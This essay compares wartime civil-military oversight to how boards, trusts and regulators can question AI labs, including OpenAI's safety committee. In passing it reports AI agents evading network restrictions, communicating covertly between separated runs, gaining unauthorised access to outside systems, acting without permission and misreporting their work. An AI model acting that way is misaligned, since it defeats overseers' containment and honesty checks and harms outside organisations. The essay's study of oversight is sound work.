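# Civil-military oversight techniques for the boards and regulators of AI labs

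## What the unequal dialogue is and who would conduct it at AI labs

The unequal dialogue is a way for civilian leaders to supervise generals in wartime. The civilian, who may have no military training, questions the generals closely and continually about their plans, expects them to argue back, and makes the final decision. Eliot Cohen, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, described the practice in *Supreme Command* (2002), a book about four leaders who won their wars: Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion.

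Directors, trustees, regulators and state attorneys general have some authority over the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They too know less about the work than the people they oversee, and many of them could not train a model or check the code of a safety test. Could they question AI developers the way Churchill questioned his generals, and would that lead to better decisions? To answer that, we need to know fairly precisely what the four leaders did and what there is to question inside an AI company.

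### The theory Cohen rejects

Cohen calls the view he opposes the normal theory of civil-military relations. Cohen (2002), in *Supreme Command in the 21st Century*, an article based on his book *Supreme Command*, describes it as a division of labour. Politicians set the objectives, provide the resources and choose a commander, then intervene again only to replace him if he fails. In the book's first chapter, reprinted on the bookseller Biblio's *Supreme Command* page, Cohen likens the general under this theory to a surgeon. The patient may decide whether to have the operation and who should perform it, but should not choose the scalpel. Likewise, a politician who asks too many questions about tactics, equipment or measures of success is meddling.

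The theory comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that civilians control an army best when they keep its officers out of politics and give them as much freedom as possible in military matters. American military schools still teach Huntington's division of labour as the normal theory, according to Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn (2021), whose *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* is course reading for senior officers at the National Defense University.

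Cohen's first objection is historical. His four leaders did what the theory forbids, and he claims they succeeded because of it. He also gives three general reasons why the theory should fail. One is that even the details of war are political. For example, Churchill had to decide whether Atlantic convoys should sail two knots faster. A faster convoy was safer for the ships in it but excluded slower ships when Britain needed their cargoes to survive. Naval training helps with estimating those risks, but it doesn't settle which ones a country should take.

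Another reason a prime minister can't simply leave decisions to the professionals is that the professionals disagree. Clemenceau had to arbitrate between his two senior generals, Ferdinand Foch and Philippe Pétain, over how to fight on the defensive. Cohen described a second disagreement to PBS NewsHour in 2002, over when to use a device for deceiving German radar. The officers in charge of Britain's bombers wanted to use it at once so that they would lose fewer aircraft. The officers in charge of air defence did not, because the Germans would then copy it and use it against British cities.

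Cohen's last reason is that officers who rise to the top in peacetime may be unfit to command in war, and he thinks a civilian can find this out only by arguing with them at length. In *Supreme Command*, a review of Cohen's book, US Navy captain van Tol (2003) makes a related point about hierarchy. Bad news does not pass easily up a chain of command, because staff officers learn to subordinate their opinions to those of their seniors. Only persistent questions from outside the chain then force the assumptions into the open.

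### Probing and dictating

Churchill's maxim was that "it is always right to probe". Cohen also warns, according to a Claremont Review of Books essay on his work, that a politician who tries to dictate military action is almost always committing a folly. A politician who probes asks for the figures, assumptions and reasoning behind a plan, in any level of detail, and keeps asking until the answers hold up or the planner changes the plan, rather than dictating a plan of their own.

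The clearest example comes from VICTOR, an exercise in January 1941 in which the British army rehearsed its response to a German invasion (Cohen, 2014). The planners assumed that five German divisions would fight their way ashore on the Norfolk coast and all be in action within 48 hours. Two months later Churchill asked how the enemy had managed this "remarkable feat". He wanted to know how many ships had carried the divisions, what naval escort they had, how many vehicles and tons of stores they had landed, what losses the planners had assumed they would suffer, and which fighters had covered the beaches. He then asked the same officers to plan a British landing of the same size on the French coast, which would make them apply their assumptions to their own forces.

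General Alan Brooke, who had run the exercise, replied on 7 April with figures, including losses of 10 per cent in the crossing and 5 to 10 per cent on landing. Churchill replied a few weeks later, pointing out that on the last two days the exercise credited the Germans with 1,500 fighter sorties and the British with 432, although the Germans had farther to fly. He also asked why the invaders should expect to capture large quantities of British petrol, but never got an answer. The correspondence petered out in mid-May.

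The details of the rehearsal mattered because the Chiefs of Staff were debating whether Britain could spare tanks for the Middle East, and the answer depended on how likely an invasion was. Churchill argued for sending them. The convoy lost one ship to a mine and delivered some 250 tanks. This doesn't prove that the planners were wrong about Norfolk, since the Germans never tried to land there. But anyone with both figures can see that the gap between 1,500 sorties and 432 needs explaining, without being a better soldier than Brooke, and can get an explanation if the general is obliged to reply.

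Cohen does not claim that Churchill's military judgment was usually better than his staff's. Churchill's advisers generally revised their views when they had no plausible answer to his questions, and he revised his when they did. Churchill also gave instructions. Before the Normandy landings, he insisted that the bombing of French railways kill fewer than 10,000 civilians, and he received reports through May 1944 on how much of that allowance remained. This firm instruction limited the political damage from the bombing but did not tell the air commanders which railway yards to hit.

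### Three conditions

The practice requires both sides to speak bluntly and stay in contact throughout, with no doubt about who has the final say. All three conditions appear in the Claremont essay's account of the book.

Both the civilian leader and the officer have to be frank. Cohen describes a head of the Royal Air Force who caught himself yelling at Churchill and apologised. Churchill told him that a man at war had no need to be nice, only to be right. Brooke argued with Churchill for years and rose to be the professional head of the army. His predecessor, John Dill, took the prime minister's insults to heart and could not return them, which made him less useful to Churchill. How rough the civilian may be is less clear than Cohen sometimes suggests. According to The Harvard Crimson (2002), he told a Harvard audience that the dialogue is "not about bullying or intimidation", yet his own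 article of that year lists bullying among the things the great war leaders did. Those leaders do not seem to have punished people for disagreeing.

Contact has to be continuous, because plans and facts change between meetings. Lincoln wrote probing letters to his generals throughout the Civil War. Clemenceau kept visiting the front, to the dismay of the French high command, and reviewed the choice of generals down to division level.

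The dialogue is unequal because the civilian has final authority. Commanders may disagree as strongly as they like in private, but they carry out the decision once the civilian has made it. This authority does not depend on the civilian being wiser. Feaver and Kohn base it on law and election, and write that civilian leaders "have a right to be wrong". The authority also helps civilians get answers before any decision arises, since a general who could safely ignore a question about petrol would probably ignore it.

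These conditions separate the dialogue from three things that resemble it. The first is deference, in which the civilian has authority but does not use it. President Lyndon Johnson let General William Westmoreland fight the ground war in South Vietnam as he saw fit, and by Cohen's account nobody seriously reviewed the general's strategy of attrition for almost three years. Westmoreland later wrote that he had never known a more thoughtful and considerate man than Johnson, which Cohen takes as a sign that something had gone wrong.

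Micromanagement is harder to distinguish from the unequal dialogue, because Cohen puts no military subject off limits to civilians and concedes that he is recommending meddling, if "selective meddling". The difference is whether the civilian uses the detail to question the military's reasoning or to take over some of its decisions. Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, selected bombing targets in North Vietnam themselves but never asked whether the search-and-destroy operations in the South rested on sound assumptions. Churchill mostly questioned the military's reasoning and left the decisions to it.

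Company directors will be most familiar with periodic reporting, in which management gives the board a presentation once a quarter, a few people ask questions and the board moves on. People can be frank in such a meeting, and the board can exercise authority, but there is no second round of discussion. If Churchill had merely filed Brooke's letter of 7 April, he would have had a good report, but no one would have challenged the sortie figures.

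### How a frontier model comes into use

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Its developer usually trains it in two stages. In pretraining, software adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection. A large run can use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, staff shape the model's behaviour with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. The model may already be running code and using other software during post-training, so it can do damage long before a customer sees it.

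During and after training, the developer runs evaluations, tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some measure dangerous abilities, such as finding weaknesses in computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Others measure conduct, such as whether the model stays within its permissions. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities does not prove that the model lacks them, because better instructions or tools may bring out an ability the testers missed.

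Two kinds of document connect the test results to decisions. A safety framework is a developer's published rules linking levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that one particular training run or deployment is acceptably safe. For example, the framework might require stronger security once a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and the developer would then have to argue in the safety case that the model is safe enough to use with its protections in place.

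A developer's own staff often use a model to write software or run experiments before the public can use it. This is called internal deployment, and sometimes no public release follows. Release can be gradual, first to a few customers and then to everyone. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it later, but one that publishes the weights for anyone to download cannot get them back.

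Management, meaning the executives who run the developer, normally makes four decisions along this path that somebody outside management might want to question:

- Whether to start a large training run. The company commits the money and the chips before anyone knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do, and the safeguards for it may not exist yet.
- Whether to continue a run after an incident, such as a model getting into a computer it had no permission to use. The engineers may have a fix and every idle day is expensive, so there is pressure to accept the first explanation that fits.
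- Whether to deploy the model internally, and with what access. There is no launch date or outside customer to draw attention to this decision, and it may give the model access to the company's own code and research.
- Whether to release the model to the public, to whom, and with which restrictions.

All four call for technical judgment. Like the question of the two knots, they also require somebody to decide how much risk is acceptable, and much of that risk falls on people outside the company.

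### Who the overseers are

An overseer, here, is anyone with some authority over an AI developer and no part in running it. There are five main kinds, with very different powers:

- A company board is the group of directors who appoint the chief executive and can dismiss him or her.
- A safety committee is a committee of directors responsible for safety and security, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.
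- A trust, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, is a body of trustees with a say in who sits on the board.
- A regulator is a public agency that applies the law on AI, such as the European Commission's AI Office.
- An attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state, and those of California and Delaware have a hand in supervising the nonprofit organisation behind OpenAI.

"Nontechnical" is too simple a description of these people, since even Cohen's four leaders differed in military experience. Lincoln had served for about a month in an Indian campaign and heard no shot fired in anger, and Clemenceau was a doctor turned journalist. *Fighting Men* (Parker, 2002), a review of Cohen's book, describes Ben-Gurion's military experience as limited. Churchill had been a cavalry officer and had headed the Admiralty in the First World War. Cohen writes that all four studied war as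 if it were their own profession and in many ways mastered it as well as their generals did, which is a lot to ask of a trustee with another job.

When PBS asked Cohen whether the model could work for leaders without such gifts, he said that the basic ideas still applied. He admired Lincoln's habit of asking what the army was trying to do and how it would do it, and he thought an average politician could have that kind of common sense. Ben-Gurion held that experts give vital advice but do not decide, and that a decision requires an open mind and common sense. Both men may be right about war, but four exceptional careers are not enough evidence that ordinary leaders can make the model work.

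AI overseers vary at least as widely in technical knowledge. An attorney general may never have written a line of code. Zico Kolter, who became chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2024, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He can follow an argument about reinforcement learning that would lose most directors, but he does not work alongside the team that runs the tests. A lawyer can learn what an evaluation is in a few weeks, but no matter how much they study, both the lawyer and Kolter have to ask the staff how many times they ran a particular evaluation before reporting the result.

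## Whether the comparison between generals and AI developers holds

Cohen wrote about statesmen and generals, and it takes an argument to get from them to the overseers of AI companies. The argument has four steps:

1. Civilian leaders who probed made better war decisions than leaders who deferred.
2. They did so by exposing untested assumptions and disagreements among experts, not by knowing more than the generals.
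3. Overseers of AI developers face experts under similar conditions.
4. So probing would improve decisions about training and deployment.

Nobody seems to have published this argument about AI companies, though several works come close. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) applies the economics of delegation to AI agents, not to the companies that build them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* asks whether the leaders of an AI project could use their systems to seize power, an old worry about generals. It recommends more oversight but doesn't discuss how to question anyone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system while that still makes a difference, and it wants those people held accountable if they fail to act. Its models are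 rocket launches, stock exchanges and car factories. Applying lessons about generals to AI developers therefore relies on an analogy, and each part of that analogy needs checking.

### Did probing lead to better decisions?

Cohen chose four leaders who won, so his cases can't show whether probing helped. We don't know how many losing leaders probed just as hard. A fair test would compare leaders who probed with leaders who deferred and count good and bad decisions in both groups.

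Cohen does discuss some civilian leaders who deferred to their generals, including Johnson in Vietnam. He also blames deference for the way the Gulf War ended in 1991. General Colin Powell, the president's chief military adviser, recommended ending the fighting early, and General Norman Schwarzkopf made concessions at the ceasefire talks that allowed Saddam Hussein to survive the revolts that followed. Van Tol sees little sign that civilian leaders asked either general the necessary questions.

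Other cases don't fit so well. According to course notes from the National Defense University, Woodrow Wilson was perhaps the only president who left a war to his generals, and his side won. The same notes describe American leaders during the Cold War as sometimes directing military operations and sometimes not, "with inconsistent results". *Command Performances*, a critical review of Cohen's book in Reason, points to leaders who interfered and lost, such as Hitler, who sent two tank groups around Moscow in July 1941, which gave the Red Army time to regroup. The reviewer complains that Cohen has no rule, other than who won, for why Lincoln was right and Hitler was wrong.

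Lincoln also dictated to his generals, which weakens any reply from Cohen that Hitler was dictating rather than probing. Michael Barone's admiring review in the Washington Examiner, *War Is Too Important to Be Left to the Generals*, notes that Lincoln often sent his generals detailed orders every day and made sure they obeyed. If Lincoln's orders count as good oversight because they worked and Hitler's as dictation because they didn't, the distinction can't explain why Lincoln succeeded and Hitler failed.

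Victory is also a narrow measure of a good decision. The Reason review asks whether Ben-Gurion ensured decades of Arab hostility by using his army to expel Palestinians in 1948. AI overseers should take this objection seriously, since a release can succeed for the company while harming other people.

There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that probing can expose a bad assumption whether or not the war goes well. Churchill's questions about the VICTOR exercise revealed the gap between 1,500 German sorties and 432 British ones, which would have been worth knowing even if the convoy carrying the tanks had sunk. This claim doesn't cover what the leader then does about the assumption.

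### Rumsfeld and the plan for Iraq

In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, seemed like one of the leaders in Cohen's book. Barone wrote that Rumsfeld talked several times a day to General Tommy Franks, who was to command the invasion of Iraq, and peppered him with questions and suggestions. Pentagon officials called Rumsfeld "brutally honest" and "abusive", which reminded Barone of Brooke's complaints about Churchill. Barone took the officers' anger as evidence that Rumsfeld was doing his job.

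After the invasion began, Brookings' *Rumsfeld and All the Army's Men* said that the adversarial relationship "seems to work". The political site Talking Points Memo said that Cohen's professional reputation depended on the outcome.

American forces took Baghdad within weeks but were badly prepared for the occupation. Brookings' *Speaking Truth to Rumsfeld* quotes an account that the 3rd Infantry Division began the occupation without a plan for it from higher headquarters. A Defense Department report found that the department had set up its postwar organisations too late for detailed planning. By 2006 several retired generals were calling for Rumsfeld to resign. Government Executive's *Stakes high in battle between Rumsfeld, generals* (2006) described the dispute as the worst breach between civilians and the military since President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951.

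Rumsfeld asked many questions but overlooked the occupation because he pressed hardest on the size of the force, where he had an answer in mind. He believed that the army was too big and that a smaller, faster force could do the job, and he wanted to prove it in Iraq. Bernard Trainor, a retired Marine general, told the Council on Foreign Relations that Rumsfeld listened to his civilian advisers and tended to ignore the military.

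Rumsfeld brought in a dissenting expert, as Cohen would recommend. Douglas Macgregor, a retired colonel, told PBS that officials asked him about an army estimate of at least 560,000 troops, and that he burst out laughing because the active army didn't have that many. Macgregor may well have been right to dismiss the estimate, but his dissent supported what Rumsfeld already thought. Among the top officers, only General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, seems to have challenged the plan effectively from the other side, by asking whether the force was large enough for the period after the invasion.

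Other officers may have held back their objections. In *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Owens (2003) defended Rumsfeld's right to question his generals as hard as he liked, but warned that officers thought he wanted "yes-men" and would not tolerate dissent. An essay from the Hoover Institution points out that the US Constitution does not require officers to keep quiet while others prepare a poor plan, so they share some of the blame. It is also unclear how much Rumsfeld dictated. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Brass Stands by Strategy*, Franks insisted that he himself had decided to start the ground war and when to start it, though a general could hardly have said otherwise in the middle of a war.

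Iraq shows that asking frequent, detailed questions is not enough if the questioner doesn't also question their own assumptions. An AI overseer could easily make the same mistake. A director who thinks the company is too cautious might grill the safety team about every test that delays a release, but never ask what happens if the model misbehaves after it is released.

### How much depended on the leaders' skill

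The Reason reviewer asks what use the examples of great leaders are to the ordinary politicians who usually govern, if great leaders are as rare as Cohen admits. The same question applies to a trustee who meets the company a few times a year.

Part of Cohen's answer is that generals know less than they seem to. A surgeon operates every week, but a general may never have run a war before, and van Tol's review describes him as in a sense as much a "novice in making the great decisions of war" as the politician. This applies only partly to AI. Developers train and test models all the time, so their staff would win most arguments about how to do it. But nobody has had much practice deciding whether to release a model that can do something no earlier model could.

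Some of the leaders' skill was preparation. Churchill noticed that the sortie figures didn't match only because he had thought to ask about fighters. He worked hard at the subject, and according to Barone he made sure he got statistics free of departmental bias and readable reports on new technology. Ben-Gurion interviewed all the Jewish military leaders before he chose his generals. An overseer with time and staff could copy much of this.

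Judgment about people is harder to copy. Feaver and Kohn write that senior civilians soon learn, as Lincoln did, that their problem is deciding which generals to listen to. When President George W. Bush considered sending more troops to Iraq in 2006, some distinguished officers advised him to do it and others advised against it. A leader can expose such a disagreement by asking questions but still has to choose whose advice to follow, and we can learn little from Cohen's four cases about how well an ordinary leader would choose.

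### Feaver's model of working and shirking

Cohen mostly assumes that generals will answer questions and carry out decisions. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, asked in *Armed Servants* (2003) when they have reason to. He started from principal-agent theory, which economists use to study how a principal, such as an employer, can get an agent, such as an employee, to do what the principal wants. The agent, which here means a person or organisation and not an AI system, has its own interests and usually knows more about the work than the principal does.

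*Agency Theory*, a paper about using Feaver's ideas in Africa, compares the problem to taking a car to a mechanic. The owner can't tell which repairs the car needs, and the mechanic earns more from the expensive ones. A general who wants to avoid an operation can likewise exaggerate what it would cost.

Feaver says that an agent is working when it does what the principal wants and shirking when it does not, regardless of effort. An officer who works long hours for a policy that civilians have rejected is shirking, and so are AI staff who work all weekend to finish a model but skip a test that the safety framework requires. Civilians choose how closely to monitor officers, and officers decide whether to comply based on how likely civilians are to notice and punish shirking.

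In simplified form, the agent complies when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from shirking.

Suppose that management would gain 10 units by skipping a long evaluation and releasing a model on time, and would lose 50 if the overseers found out. The chance of detection then has to exceed 10/50, or 20 per cent. If it is only 15 per cent, the expected penalty is 7.5 and skipping the evaluation pays. The overseers could change management's calculation by acting on any of the terms:

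- They could raise the chance of detection to 25 per cent, which brings the expected penalty to 12.5. Access to the test records might do this, or a dissent channel that lets the testers report the omission.
- They could raise the penalty to 80, for an expected penalty of 12. A regulator might do so with a larger fine, or a board by making clear that it would dismiss the executive responsible.
- They could reduce the gain to 7, just under the original expected penalty of 7.5, for instance by no longer paying bonuses for meeting release dates.

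This arithmetic assumes that punishment always follows detection. Feaver's main addition to the usual theory is that it may not. If the overseers punish only half the cases they detect, the penalty averages 25 per detected case, and detection has to exceed 40 per cent to deter shirking. If they punish one case in five, the penalty averages 10, and management would be no worse off for shirking even if detection were certain.

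Owens uses Feaver's account to explain why American officers behaved differently in different decades. After Truman fired MacArthur, a popular hero who had publicly opposed him over the Korean War, officers expected punishment for defiance. In the 1990s civilians monitored them closely, but President Bill Clinton was in a weak position with the military and punishment seemed unlikely, so leaks and foot-dragging increased. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) regard both MacArthur's conduct and Powell's scuttling of Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly as clear insubordination. Powell, unlike MacArthur, kept his post.

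Overseers of an AI company are unlikely to be able to replace monitoring with the threat of severe punishment. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* explains the economist Gary Becker's point that the cheapest deterrent combines a tiny chance of detection with an enormous penalty. For an AI company, that penalty would be something like closing the company or dismissing its whole leadership, and management can guess that a board would hesitate to do either. Moderate penalties deter misconduct only when the chance of detection is good.

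Feaver's model also assumes that the agent knows it is shirking. Brooke's planners probably weren't shirking when they credited the Germans with 1,500 sorties; they hadn't checked the figure against the British one. A penalty can't correct a mistake that nobody has noticed, and it may discourage people from looking, because a company doesn't have to report the results of a test it never runs. Cohen's questions are useful against honest mistakes, and Feaver's penalties give management a reason to answer the questions truthfully.

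### How AI developers differ from generals

Generals want bigger budgets and more freedom from civilians, but unlike AI developers, they don't own what they run or profit from selling it. Developers have also committed enormous sums to their models. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large gains a lot from releasing on schedule. If the gain in the worked example were 30 instead of 10, detection would have to exceed 60 per cent. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes a related problem for governments, which are legally responsible for military action but rely on commercial suppliers for the AI models their armed forces use.

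Developers also lack the military officer's professional ethic of obeying civilians. Roosevelt's army and navy chiefs opposed his decision to invade North Africa in 1942, then accepted it with what Cohen calls "outraged but dutiful muteness". Feaver thinks his model applies only where the military accepts that civilians have the right to punish it.

In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's models. According to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to change the company's terms, then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The American Enterprise Institute's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* describes one side talking about command and law and the other about alignment and technical uncertainty, with each taking the other's vocabulary as bad faith.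 The Pentagon was a customer, not an overseer, but a regulator and a lab could misread each other in the same way.

A board is better placed than a regulator here, because executives accept that directors can dismiss them. *Agency Theory* also disputes Feaver's claim that the agent must accept punishment. A weak civilian government can get help from outside, as in 1998, when southern African states intervened in Lesotho in response to a suspected coup. A board that could not discipline its management might similarly rely on a regulator, if the regulator had the information it needed and was willing to act.

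Lincoln fired generals until he found ones he liked, but AI developers are much harder to replace. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake* argues that the government might be able to force Anthropic to train a new model but could not force it to train a good one, since the company would be unlikely to assign its best researchers. However, *Could a company overpower nations?* observes that the leading companies are within months of one another and their products are fairly interchangeable. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy reports that OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon shortly after the break with Anthropic. But that competition mostly helps customers, since a director of Anthropic can't swap its researchers for OpenAI's.

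Churchill could hear the air defence officers contradict the bomber officers. Feaver counts rivalry between services among his "fire alarms", meaning third parties who watch the agent for their own reasons. An AI company has no rival service, and its safety and product teams usually answer to the same executives. It does have employees who disagree, sometimes in public. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that tests whether safety methods work, stayed and said that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI aligned with human intentions. A determined overseer could find such people, but no one has the job of putting their case to the board.

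Speed is a more practical difficulty. Churchill's correspondence about VICTOR ran from March to mid-May. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a series of incidents at OpenAI between May and July 2026, in which AI agents got around network restrictions during training and evaluations and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents were using, but they built another within days of evaluations restarting. Letters are too slow for incidents like these, so overseers would have to decide in advance what stops a run, just as stock exchanges set in advance how far prices must fall to halt trading. Release decisions are easier to slow down, if overseers have the power to delay them until their questions are answered.

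Developers cannot fully predict their own models, and this difference weakens the comparison most. A general may misjudge the enemy, but he usually knows what his own tanks will do. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. If a director had asked in June whether the agents were staying within their limits, an honest engineer might well have given a reassuring answer.

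### Repeated tests and searchable logs

AI overseers have one advantage over Churchill. Nobody could stage the invasion of Norfolk to see whether the Germans would lose 10 per cent of their force in the crossing, so Brooke's figure remained a guess. An AI company can rerun an evaluation with better instructions or more attempts, or give it to a different team. It can also log what its agents do, so people can later search for things they had not thought to look for at the time.

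After OpenAI disclosed its incidents, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Directors need no training in machine learning to ask whether the same thing has happened at their own lab, how many records the staff searched, and what they found. But logs are of little use until someone knows what to look for, and Anthropic learned that only from another company's incidents, though it already held the transcripts. Repeated tests can also give the same wrong result. A scientific panel established by the UN General Assembly has warned that safeguards may fail once AI systems can understand them and plan around them.

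The case for probing AI developers is therefore narrower than Cohen's case for probing generals. Probing should improve decisions when the company has the evidence, or could get it by running another test, and when management would lose more by hiding it than by producing it. It will help much less when the staff don't yet know what to test for.

Better records may also change what the two sides bargain over. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) proposed that as civilians became able to watch operations more closely and commanders saw their autonomy disappearing, the two would bargain more, tacitly, over the resources a president committed to a crisis. An AI company's management might bargain over the records themselves, for example by giving overseers every log from its evaluations but none from its internal deployments.

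## What boards, safety committees and trusts can demand

An overseer's leverage in bargaining for records depends on what management has to hand over anyway and what the overseer can do if management refuses. An information right is an enforceable claim to documents, data, meetings or people. A power to stop lets the overseer block or delay a decision, such as a model release. A power to remove lets it dismiss the people who made the decision, or replace the directors who could dismiss them. Churchill had all three over his generals. Overseers of AI companies usually have one or two, sometimes weaker than the company's announcements suggest.

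### A veto without information, and information without a veto

Two hypothetical companies each have a safety committee. One committee can block any release but sees only management's slides. The other can read every test record and talk to every engineer but can only make recommendations.

Each company wants to release a model. Staff have tested whether it can break into a corporate network, and the safety framework requires extra safeguards if it succeeds in more than 10 per cent of attempts. In the standard test it succeeded 2 times in 50, or 4 per cent. An engineer then gave it better tools, and it succeeded 9 times in 50, or 18 per cent. Management considers the test with better tools unrealistic and leaves it out of the slides.

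The veto committee sees only the 4 per cent figure and approves the release. The advice committee sees both figures and recommends a delay, but the chief executive releases the model on schedule. In both cases the public gets the model without the extra safeguards. In Feaver's terms, neither committee deters much, because the veto committee has almost no chance of detecting the omission and the advice committee cannot impose a penalty.

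The veto committee is still in the better position if it knows how to use its veto. It can get information by refusing to approve anything until it has seen every version of the test, because management loses money for each day of delay. The advice committee can't turn its information into power so easily. It would have to persuade somebody who already has power, such as the full board, or resign in public.

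But the veto committee can make this trade only over decisions that need its approval. If management can deploy a model internally or resume a training run without asking, the committee has no approval to withhold and may never learn of the decision. The advice committee might at least find the decision in the records.

The power to remove executives works later and more bluntly. A board that discovered the missing 18 per cent could dismiss the executive who left it out, which would probably lead executives to report more honestly next time. But it couldn't recall a model whose weights were already public. Boards also have reason to hesitate, since OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 and he soon returned.

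### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's safety committee began as an advisory body that included management. In May 2024, OpenAI announced that four directors, including Altman, would lead it, joined by five senior employees, among them the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment (OpenAI, 2024). The committee, several of whose members would be reviewing their own work, had 90 days to evaluate the company's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board.

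In September 2024 OpenAI's board gave its safety committee authority to oversee and review safety practices in developing and deploying models. Altman left the committee that year and Zico Kolter took the chair. By late 2025 it had four members, and the three besides Kolter also sat on the company's board (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). One was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command.

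The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, and not to the company.
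- The company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards, or halt a release, even where the model falls below the risk thresholds that would otherwise bar it.
- The chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all meetings of its board and board committees. The chair also receives whatever information those directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety and security.
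- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders.

The nonprofit can also still appoint and remove the company's directors as long as it holds a special class of stock. Delaware obtained much the same commitments, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the committee as a "critical decision maker". Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had, but OpenAI now has to warn California before materially changing that authority.

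The power to halt a release even when the model is below the thresholds is unusually strong, because the committee doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule. In the imagined case, it could stop the model over the 4 per cent just because it found the test unconvincing.

The chair's information right gives Kolter only what the company's directors receive, so if management leaves the 18 per cent out of the board papers, he isn't entitled to it either. He could try two other routes. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), lets the committee "require reports and information from OpenAI Leadership". The memorandum also obliges the company to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its models, research and employees, and the nonprofit's board settles disagreements between the two about what is reasonable.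 Together these come close to the advice committee's access, provided somebody knows what to ask for.

It is harder to say which decisions the committee controls. Of management's four decisions on the way to a release, only the release itself clearly falls under the power to halt. The approval right may well extend to training runs and internal deployment, since the committee's remit includes model development. But Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its interpretation of "safety and security". The group includes lawyers from two advocacy organisations and regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, so it is not a neutral judge of OpenAI. That matters less here because the group is asking for a document, and whether the document exists is a question of fact.

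### What the committee is known to have done

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later he had to answer under oath, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript. Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

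The testimony is the best evidence that the committee does anything. The informal delays are more interesting than the formal ones because they show how a veto committee gets data in practice. The company needs the committee's final review, so it waits until the committee has its data.

It is less clear how much the delays achieved, because the public doesn't know which models they affected, how long they lasted or what the committee had found. The committee may have caught two serious problems in time, or its two formal requests may only have added a few days of testing. The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, because management has little reason to fight a request that causes it little trouble. This evidence also concerns only releases, and it is still not public whether OpenAI told the committee about the containment failures that preceded the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

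GPT-6.1 Astra is not clearly a third case, because none of the three reports cited here mentions the committee. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports the company's confirmation that the model fell short on safety. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, and credits the company's safety team with finding that, in internal tests, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, which relays a CNBC report, also describes the decision as the company's.

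So there is no public evidence that the committee took part. It may have done so confidentially, or it may have influenced the decision indirectly, if management shelved the model because it expected a veto. But without such evidence, the episode shouldn't count as a use of the committee's powers. It is good news about OpenAI that its own safety staff could stop a release, or persuade the people who could, but this isn't evidence of what the company's overseers can do.

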